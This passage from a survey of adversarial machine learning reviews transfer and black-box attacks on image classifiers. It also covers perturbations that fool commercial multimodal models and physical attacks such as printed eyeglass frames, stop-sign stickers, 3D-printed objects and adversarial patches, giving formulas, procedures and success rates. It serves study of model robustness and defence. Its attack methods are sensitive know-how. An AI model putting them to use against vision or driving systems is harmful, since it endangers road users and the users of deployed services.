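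The perpendicular argument is less secure than it looked in 2016, because the team used DeepFool to approximate the smallest perturbations. In the later SuperDeepFool experiments, DeepFool's perturbations for a ResNet-18 were far from perpendicular to the boundary. The 38% result doesn't depend on the perturbations being perpendicular. Whatever the 100 directions represent geometrically, perturbations along them cause misclassifications on images that weren't used to choose them. These directions explain only part of the effect, since the full algorithm more than doubles that fooling rate by choosing one direction carefully.

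### Moving a universal perturbation to another network

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small MNIST networks in 2013. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it for universal perturbations on ImageNet, with the ℓ∞ limit of 10. A row of the table shows how often one network's perturbation fooled each of the six networks.

| Made for | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
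|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| VGG-19 | 58.0% | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

Transfer is strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The VGG-19 perturbation fooled each of the other networks more than half the time, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target network could add it to any photograph and have a reasonable chance of fooling it.

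An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each picture usually does better than one who uses a single universal perturbation. In a comparison of black-box attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, *RobustBlack* (2024) reports success rates of 8.89% for a universal perturbation and 57.77% for MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM that carries over part of each gradient to the next step.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

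A transfer attack needs a network whose gradients the attacker can compute. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues built one using only the labels that the target returned. Their attacker didn't know the target's design, training data or output probabilities.

They first tried asking the target to label noise images, but the substitute learned nothing useful from them. Their method instead starts with a few realistic images and adds more where the labels are likely to change:

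1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the substitute. A convolutional network is a sensible choice for images.
3. Ask the target to label every image in the set.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. Make an altered copy of each image, add the copies to the set and return to the third step.

For an image x that the target labels c, the altered copy is

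x + λ sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

where F_c is the substitute's output for class c and λ is the step size. The copy moves in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, and the target's label for it helps to correct the substitute's decision boundary there. The aim is to copy the target's boundaries with few queries, even if the substitute classifies ordinary images badly.

The researchers tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on its users' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. As the attackers, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 images to train a substitute. The substitute classified only 67% of MNIST test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples made on it with ε = 0.3. Starting from 150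 real MNIST test images instead of the drawn digits raised this to 84.24%. As ε grew, the network labelled most of the altered digits 4 or 8.

As in the 2014 MNIST experiments, changes of this size were easy to see. Papernot and colleagues also used simpler linear substitutes to fool classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, with success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

They conclude that the substitute's design has a limited effect. Their results suggest that it matters quite a lot, since the success rate at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs, and the most successful design was a copy of the target's. The substitute can also be a different kind of model from the target. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression both worked as substitutes for every type of classifier tested except decision trees.

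### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

Adversarial examples transfer between networks much less often when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this with three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples, meant to cause any wrong label, were made on one network and reduced the accuracy of the others to between 5% and 39%. When the examples targeted a particular label, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 grey levels. Perturbations smaller than 2 levels still fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly.

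Liu and colleagues reasoned that an example that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They averaged the networks' probabilities and minimised

−log(Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t | x + r)) + λ‖r‖

where pᵢ(t | x + r) is the probability that network i gives the target label t, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. In practice they set λ to zero and relied on starting from the original picture to keep the change limited. They attacked four networks at a time and tested the results on the fifth.

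| Network left out | Gave the target label (targeted attack) | Still correct (untargeted attack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 5% |

The targeted attack worked best on the ResNets, probably because the ensemble still contained two similar networks when one ResNet was left out. The attack used perturbations of about 30 grey levels, while the untargeted attack needed only 17. The researchers report that larger perturbations did not help when they attacked a single network, so the improvement came from the ensemble.

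The researchers also sent the images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. They judged that 18% of the ensemble's targeted examples received a label close to the target, compared with 2% of those made using VGG-16 alone.

To see why untargeted transfer is easier, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that different networks assigned across a flat slice of image space around a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other a random direction. The region with the correct label had a similar outline for every network, so a step that left it on one network usually left it on the others too, which is enough for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack has to reach the region for one particular label, and further from the photograph the networks assigned different labels to the same points. No network assigned more than 21 of its 1,000 labels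 on the slice, so most targets couldn't be reached there. This also helps explain why one-step gradient attacks rarely produce a chosen label.

The maps show a single photograph. In a measurement over more images, the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular to one another for most images. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to different networks learning similar weights, and this result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that idea on ImageNet. The networks' boundaries can still have similar shapes even if each network's steepest route to them is different.

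### CLIP encoders and commercial multimodal models

Many recent systems don't have a fixed list of labels. CLIP, for example, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It can classify a picture by comparing the picture's vector with those of the class names. Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, often use a CLIP image encoder. Since many CLIP encoders are public, attackers have plenty of substitute models for developing perturbations.

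Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used as many as 64 of these encoders to make one universal perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255. It makes an encoder's vector for the altered picture as different as possible from its vector for the original. To save computation, each step uses only a few encoders, mostly those the perturbation currently fools least.

They tested the perturbation on nine CLIP encoders outside that pool. It removed 63.4% of the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 75.6% over eight datasets. The average was 48.4% with a single substitute and 69.2% with a pool of 16. Choosing encoders at random from that pool still gave 66.9%, so most of the gain came from having more encoders rather than from the selection rule.

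The same perturbation also reduced four open multimodal models' scores for describing photographs from the MSCOCO dataset by 29% to 64%. Examples made on ordinary ImageNet classifiers have transferred less well to commercial models. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), the best earlier attack lowered the average accuracy of five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from 79.18% to 56.80%. The paper's new attack lowered it by over nine points more.

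Targeted attacks on commercial models now usually start with two photographs. The attacker alters one until several public encoders give it a vector close to that of the other, then asks the commercial model to describe the altered photograph. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which compares random crops of the two photographs, and claimed success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

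*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with O-Attack. Earlier attacks compared only the encoders' final outputs, while O-Attack also compares several late layers. It switches off random parts of the encoders during the search so that the perturbation depends less on the details of any one encoder. An attack counts as successful if the target system's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture get a similarity rating above 0.5 from a language model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

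The table gives average success rates on six commercial models: GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. MPCAttack was the strongest earlier attack on average.

| ℓ∞ limit | M-Attack | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 69.7% | 81.4% |

Perturbation size matters a great deal, and even 8/255 is twice the usual limit for testing defences on ImageNet. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the model. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

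Success rates also depend on how researchers define success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with perturbations limited to 16/255. But it counted an attack as successful at a similarity of just 0.3, and on GPT-5 only 22% of the descriptions matched all three keywords for the target picture. The attack hides parts of the picture, queries the target model about what is visible and concentrates the perturbation on the areas that most affect the answers. Querying an open model instead lowered the success rates by only four to six points.

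M-Attack's results show how hard it is to compare such papers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured its success rate at 96% on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. Nie and colleagues' stricter threshold could explain their lower figure for GPT but not their higher one for Claude, so differences in the model versions or the attack's set-up must also matter.

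Some newer models resist transferred attacks better than their predecessors. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack that alters both a picture and its caption succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but 33% of the time on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini.

Researchers are also trying to find a single perturbation that can be added to any image to move a commercial model's output towards a chosen target. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports a higher success rate on new images than the best earlier universal attack, by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

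## 2016 onwards: attacks on printed photographs, road signs and solid objects

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker gives the network a file with exact pixel values. When the network's input comes from a camera, the attacker can only change what is in front of the camera. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and cameras add noise, blur and compression. Distance changes how many pixels an object covers, and angle and lighting change the values of those pixels. Until 2016, researchers didn't know whether a perturbation of a few grey levels would still fool a network after all these changes.

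### Photographs of printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested this on Inception v3 with ImageNet pictures. They compared FGSM with two multi-step versions of it. The "basic iterative" attack accepts any wrong label, while the "least likely class" attack aims for the label the network considers least probable. The test had four stages:

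1. Print the original and perturbed pictures side by side on office paper, with QR codes in the corners of the sheet.
2. Photograph the sheet by hand with a phone, roughly straight on and in normal indoor light.
3. Use the QR codes to straighten the photograph and crop out each picture automatically.
4. Run the network on the cropped pictures.

The researchers deliberately left the lighting, distance and angle to vary a little, and they did nothing to prepare the perturbations for printing.

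"Adversarial examples in the physical world" (2016) reports a "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that the network labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed. The rate covers only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A rate of 0% means that the network still mislabelled all of them in the photographs.

Each experiment used 102 pictures, which the researchers either picked at random or selected to favour the attacker. They selected a picture only if the network labelled the original correctly and gave the perturbed file a wrong label with at least 80% confidence. The table shows the destruction rates, with ε in grey levels.

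| ε | FGSM, random | FGSM, selected | Basic iterative, random | Basic iterative, selected | Least likely class, random | Least likely class, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

FGSM was the weakest of the three attacks on digital files, but it survived printing and photographing best. The least-likely-class attack with ε = 16 reduced accuracy on randomly chosen pictures to 1% for the digital files, but accuracy was 60% for the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing destroy more easily.

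Selecting favourable pictures helped FGSM but made both iterative attacks less likely to survive being printed and photographed. According to the researchers, an iterative attack often reaches high confidence by fitting pixel values very closely to one another, and the camera disturbs that fit. An attacker therefore can't rely on the network's confidence in a digital file to predict which print will work.

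The destruction rate makes the attacks look slightly more effective than they are, because it counts any wrong label as a surviving attack, including mistakes caused by the photography itself. With randomly chosen pictures and ε = 16, the network mislabelled about 64% of the photographed FGSM pictures, but also about 20% of the photographed originals.

The team applied each distortion separately to 1,000 digital pictures to find out which ones mattered. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks. The team also showed that a printed picture of a washing machine could fool a phone app running a different network from the one they had attacked.

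### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition by printing patterned eyeglass frames for people to wear. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but by as much as they liked, whereas Kurakin and colleagues made slight changes to every pixel of a photograph that lay flat and filled the cropped image.

They called an untargeted attack of this kind "dodging" and a targeted one "impersonation".

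The attack minimises the usual loss for the chosen label plus two terms that make the pattern physically practical. The first is for smoothness. Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so the attack penalises them through the total variation:

TV(r) = Σᵢⱼ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel. A frame of one solid colour scores zero inside its edges, while static scores very high.

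The second term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour p̂ in the pattern, the attack measures its distance from every colour p in a set of printable colours, multiplies the distances together, and adds up the results:

NPS = Σ over p̂ of Π over p of |p̂ − p|

If p̂ is printable, one of the distances is zero, so their product, the score, is also zero. The score is large only when p̂ is far from the printable colours.

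Sharif and colleagues attacked versions of a 39-layer face-recognition network that its developers had trained on 2,622 celebrities. They retrained its last part to recognise groups that included themselves, one of ten people and one of 143. The two retrained networks correctly identified 97.43% and 96.75% of ordinary photographs.

Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation depended heavily on the wearer and the target. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts and one woman passed as a male target in 88%, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

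These are white-box results from three people, with little variation in pose, distance or lighting. Sharif and colleagues also demonstrated impersonation against a commercial system without knowing its internals. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, the team's 2018 follow-up, treats printability as one example of the requirements an attack may have to meet besides keeping the perturbation small.

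### The moving-camera objection

As a car approaches a road sign, the sign grows from a few pixels to hundreds in the camera image. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this change would make physical attacks mostly harmless. A perturbation might fool the network at one distance, but the network would classify the sign correctly in most other frames, so a simple majority vote over recent frames would give the right answer.

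One team tested FGSM, an iterative attack and L-BFGS on photographs of stop signs. The perturbations were large, with an ε of 51 grey levels for FGSM. One set of altered images targeted YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a detector that finds and labels objects in a whole scene, and the other targeted a sign classifier. The team printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and calculated destruction rates.

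| Attack | Detector, 0.5 m | Detector, 1.5 m | Classifier, 0.5 m | Classifier, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative | 32% | 86% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on the YOLO detector is the clearest evidence in their favour. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered prints. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% and 28%, so the perturbation made almost no difference. But YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints at that distance, which leaves few signs for a comparison.

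FGSM on the classifier is an exception, because more of its examples still worked from further away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser patterns in perturbations made for the classifier, which a camera can still pick up at a distance. Each perturbation therefore has a range of distances at which it works best.

The researchers also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the perturbed signs. In one video, it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and "stop sign" in the rest, and the team thought even this error was probably an ordinary mistake.

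All three attacks optimise a single view of the sign, so these results don't rule out an attack designed for a moving camera. The team's attack on the detector was also crude. It tried to change every number in YOLO's output, including the positions of objects, which the researchers acknowledged may have made it weaker. They asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical importance.

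### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such examples by including the changes of view in the optimisation. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT, the technique that also defeated the randomised defences in the 2018 audit. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as random rotations, changes of scale and changes of lighting, and then solves this problem:

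maximise E[ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) ]

subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is the original, x′ the adversarial version and yₜ the target label. The function t is one transformation from T, and E is the average over all transformations in T. The distance d compares the two versions after the transformation, because that is how they appear in the camera's image.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the attack estimates it:

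1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current version and compute the gradient of the target's log-probability.
3. Average the gradients and take a step in that direction.
4. Repeat with new transformations.

For example, a change to one pixel might raise the target's log-probability by 2 when the camera faces the object and lower it by 3 from the side. An attacker optimizing for the front view alone would keep the change, but one using EOT with equal weight on both views would reject it because it lowers the average log-probability by 0.5.

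In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the size limit with a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner had done for single images. They measured distance in the LAB colour space, where equal distances correspond roughly to equal perceived differences.

With solid objects, the attacker changes the texture, the flat colour pattern that wraps around the shape. A 3D renderer then draws the object from some angle. Athalye and colleagues treat this drawing as one more transformation, and for any fixed pose and lighting it has a simple form:

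t(x) = Mx + b

Each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. The matrix M holds the weights, and b holds the constants, including the background. If a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one point on the texture and 30% from the next, 70% of its gradient goes back to the first point and 30% to the second. The renderer must compute a new M and b for every pose. To save time, the researchers used batches of 40 poses and reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next.

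"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports attacks on Inception v3 with random target labels. The flat-image test used 1,000 adversarial examples, each under 1,000 new random transformations, and the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. The test on simulated solid objects used ten shapes with 20 targets each, and the average over the 200 objects was 83.4%. A minority of these objects produced the target label much less often than the rest. The perturbations on solid objects had to be about a hundred times as large per pixel as those on flat images.

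The team then had two objects 3D-printed in colour, a turtle meant to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball meant to be classified as "espresso". The random transformations for these objects also included camera noise and errors in the printed colours. The team took 100 photographs of each object from a wide range of viewpoints.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
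| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled the unaltered turtle and baseball correctly every time. It labelled the altered turtle a rifle in 82% of photographs, despite a caption in the paper that reads "at every viewpoint", and labelled it correctly in only 2%. The results answer Lu and colleagues' question, at least for a classifier whose weights the attacker knows.

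Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes an attack robust only to the conditions the attacker includes, and a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible perturbation. Adversarial patches, also from 2017, are printed images optimized over the same kind of average so that they work almost anywhere in a scene.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worked on full-size road signs. They doubted that simulated transformations could capture everything that happens outdoors, so they combined them with real photographs of signs from different distances and angles. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, solves

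minimise λ‖M·r‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·r)), y*) ]

Here M is a mask, not the rendering matrix above. It is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 everywhere else, which keeps the perturbation out of the background. NPS is the printability score from the eyeglass study. The last term averages the loss for the target label y* over pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match each picture.

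The perturbations were easy to see. The researchers tried posters that covered the whole sign and looked like a faded original, and black-and-white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art. They reasoned that drivers are used to vandalised signs and would ignore the changes.

Their main target, LISA-CNN, was a small network with three convolutional layers. It chose between 17 kinds of American road sign and was right on 91% of test images. The attack aimed to turn "stop" into "speed limit 45". The study had two stages:

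- In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side.
- In the drive-by test, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet (76 metres) away and drove straight towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame.

An image counted as a success only if the network labelled the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

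| Attack on LISA-CNN | Laboratory images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, poster | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | 66.67% | not reported |
| Right-turn sign, poster | 73.33% | not reported |

Where the laboratory column shows 100%, the attack succeeded on all 15 images. Some of those successes were narrow. When the sign with abstract stickers was viewed from 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the network gave it a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and 31% of being a stop sign.

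A second network, trained mostly on German signs, classified 95.7% of its test images correctly. Stickers designed for it worked in 80% of laboratory images and 87.5% of drive-by frames. The team also attacked Inception v3, a much larger network, by putting stickers on household objects. Inception v3 labelled a microwave "phone" in 9 out of 10 images and a coffee mug "cash machine" in 10 out of 14.

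These results show that an attack can work even when the camera is moving. A majority vote over frames would have given the wrong sign in both drive-by tests on LISA-CNN. But the researchers had cropped every image by hand, so the sign was always neatly framed. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to about 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on the other network. The rates were 90% and 100% if any wrong label counted as a success.

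### Why a detector is harder to fool

A car has no one to crop signs for a classifier, so it needs a detector, which searches the whole scene, draws boxes around objects and labels them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the road-sign team's own images and videos. Both detectors found every adversarial stop sign in the paper's images, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as the real one. The researchers gave no counts or significance tests for the videos because they considered the effect too obvious to need them.

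They offered several reasons why a classifier of cropped signs is an easier target:

- Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance, and some of the effect of angle. The perturbation then has much less variation to survive.
- The road-sign classifiers used images of 32 by 32 pixels, while each prediction in YOLO draws on an area of at least 64 by 64. In a smaller image, an attacker may need to change fewer pixels.
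- Detectors place their boxes inaccurately, so the pattern can appear in many positions within the box.
- A detector can also use the surroundings, such as the pole and the street.

The usual score for a predicted box is the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box of the right size but shifted left by a third of the sign's width scores 0.5, which is enough to count as correct in a common test. The adversarial pattern has to work despite shifts that large.

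These arguments are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. A simpler possible explanation is that the attack failed to transfer. Eykholt and colleagues had designed their signs for LISA-CNN, a very different network from YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and targeted examples often transfer badly. Lu and colleagues said that detectors might still be vulnerable, but that nobody had yet shown this with a physical object.

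Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves produced patterns that fooled both detectors, including as physical objects, though the perturbations had to be large (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). Eykholt's team also adapted RP2 to attack detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that stopped YOLO v2 from detecting a stop sign from up to 30 feet (9 metres) away, indoors and outdoors. The paper left moving vehicles as an open question.

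*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) describes two kinds of attack on newer versions of the detectors. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't there. The team put stickers on a real stop sign and ran the detectors on videos of it.

By the end of 2018, researchers no longer disputed that physical attacks on detectors were possible. But these experiments ran research software on recorded video or a laptop-style set-up, and none showed how a production car would respond.

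### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers altered speed-limit signs without access to the system's internals and reported that the signs consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions. Because the result comes from one car, it is weak evidence about cars in general.

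In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose three published hiding attacks that had transferred between networks in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, a later version of the attack in *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack whose developers had reported success against a commercial car. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them.

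The researchers made each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, so there were five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two detectors for each pair gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

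Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both with a stop sign and on the same car, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The 2022 attack failed on all four cars, and no attack on the speed-limit sign worked on the one vulnerable car.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted all sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four.

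### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored signs in memory. To check, they parked each car, put a sign in view for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted in every trial as if the sign were there. These three kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took.

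A hiding attack on such a car has to work for the whole approach, since one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains m separate chances to store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. The chances of overall success are

hiding: xᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of success on each frame (x = 0.5), then over five frames (m = 5) a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. Earlier papers generally reported the average success per frame, which would be 50% for both.

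The team applied a more detailed version of this formula to the three hiding attacks, using printed signs outdoors and white-box access to the detectors. RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% per frame to an estimated 6.6% for the whole approach. The attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, and the 2022 attack from 47.5% to 5.2%. In transfer tests on six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

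The formula assumes that success at one distance is independent of success at the next. But a sign that fools a detector at 20 metres may be more likely to fool it at 18, which would make the hiding attacks stronger than estimated.

Memory also can't explain all the failures on the real cars. One of the four cars showed no sign of memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. The car on which two attacks succeeded did have a memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own software probably explain the results on these two cars better.

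The slow speed may also have made the attacks look weaker, because the car had far more chances to recognise the sign than it would on a normal road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point to the sign at 5 miles per hour, but less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour.

The tests measured what appeared on the driver's display, not whether a car would brake or change speed. An attentive driver could still see the stop sign, but a car that controls its own speed might depend on what its system detects. Wang and colleagues tried only sign-hiding attacks on the cars, so they have not confirmed their prediction that faking a sign would work more often than hiding one.

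## 2017 onwards: adversarial patches

Road-sign stickers and patterned glasses are visible attacks designed for one kind of sign or one wearer. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead designed a printed sticker that makes a classifier label almost any scene "toaster", wherever the sticker appears in the picture.

Anyone can see an adversarial patch, but the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in view. One person can compute a patch and post it online for others to print. Universal perturbations also work on most photographs, but they change every pixel, so nobody can add one to a real scene by placing an object in it.

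Brown and colleagues also doubted that hiding an attack from people matters much in practice. Many systems run without anyone checking each image, and a person who notices the sticker may take it for art.

### Computing the patch

The method relies on an operator, A(p, x, l, t). It applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch p and pastes the result over the picture x at position l. Pasting replaces the pixels underneath and leaves the rest of the picture exactly as it was. The attacker then solves this problem:

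maximise over p: E[ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here y* is the target label and E is the average over random training images, positions and transformations. This extends expectation over transformation (EOT) by also varying the scene.

Because of the logarithm, the optimisation favours patches that work across scenes. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.9 in one scene and 0.001 in another, while a second patch gives it 0.3 in both. The first has the higher average probability, but the second has the higher average log-probability (−1.2 compared with −3.5), so the optimisation selects it.

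### Tests on five ImageNet networks

Brown and colleagues used five networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They compared four kinds of patch:

- An ensemble patch, optimised on all five networks and tested on all five.
- A single-model patch, optimised and tested on the same network.
- A black-box patch, optimised on four networks and tested on the fifth.
- A picture of a real toaster, as a control.

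For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 random test images. They published the success rates only as curves. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), the curves show that a patch made with access to the network must cover about 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a square about 71 pixels on each side.

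The picture of a toaster did much worse at the same sizes, so the patch's effect doesn't come only from looking like a toaster. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) reports a similar comparison, averaged over ten random target classes. Its new method and Brown and colleagues' method performed about equally well, and both beat pasting in a large image of the target class.

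A patch that works in any scene has to make a much larger change than an attack on one picture. Karmon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which altering a single pixel changed the label of about 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures. But those pictures are tiny, the attack chose the pixel separately for each one, and any wrong label counted as a success.

Brown and colleagues also disguised the patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern during the optimisation and cutting it into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patch has to be larger to achieve similar success. Karmon and colleagues put the area needed at about 35% of the picture, or a square about 133 pixels on each side.

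For the physical test, the team printed an ensemble patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. When the team placed the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The demonstration used one of the five networks that the patch was made with, and the paper gives no success rate for printed patches.

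The patch transferred only weakly to Demitasse, a phone app for recognising objects, and had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest that the colours may be the reason, because they hadn't restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well. The app also ran an unfamiliar network, and the test can't show whether the colours or the network weakened the effect.

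### The salience explanation

Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so on their account a network has to learn which object is the most salient.

Karmon and colleagues tested smaller patches, which measured 42 by 42 pixels on a 299 by 299 picture, about 2% of the area, and did not cover the main object. Their attack raises the target class's logit while lowering the logit of the class the model currently predicts.

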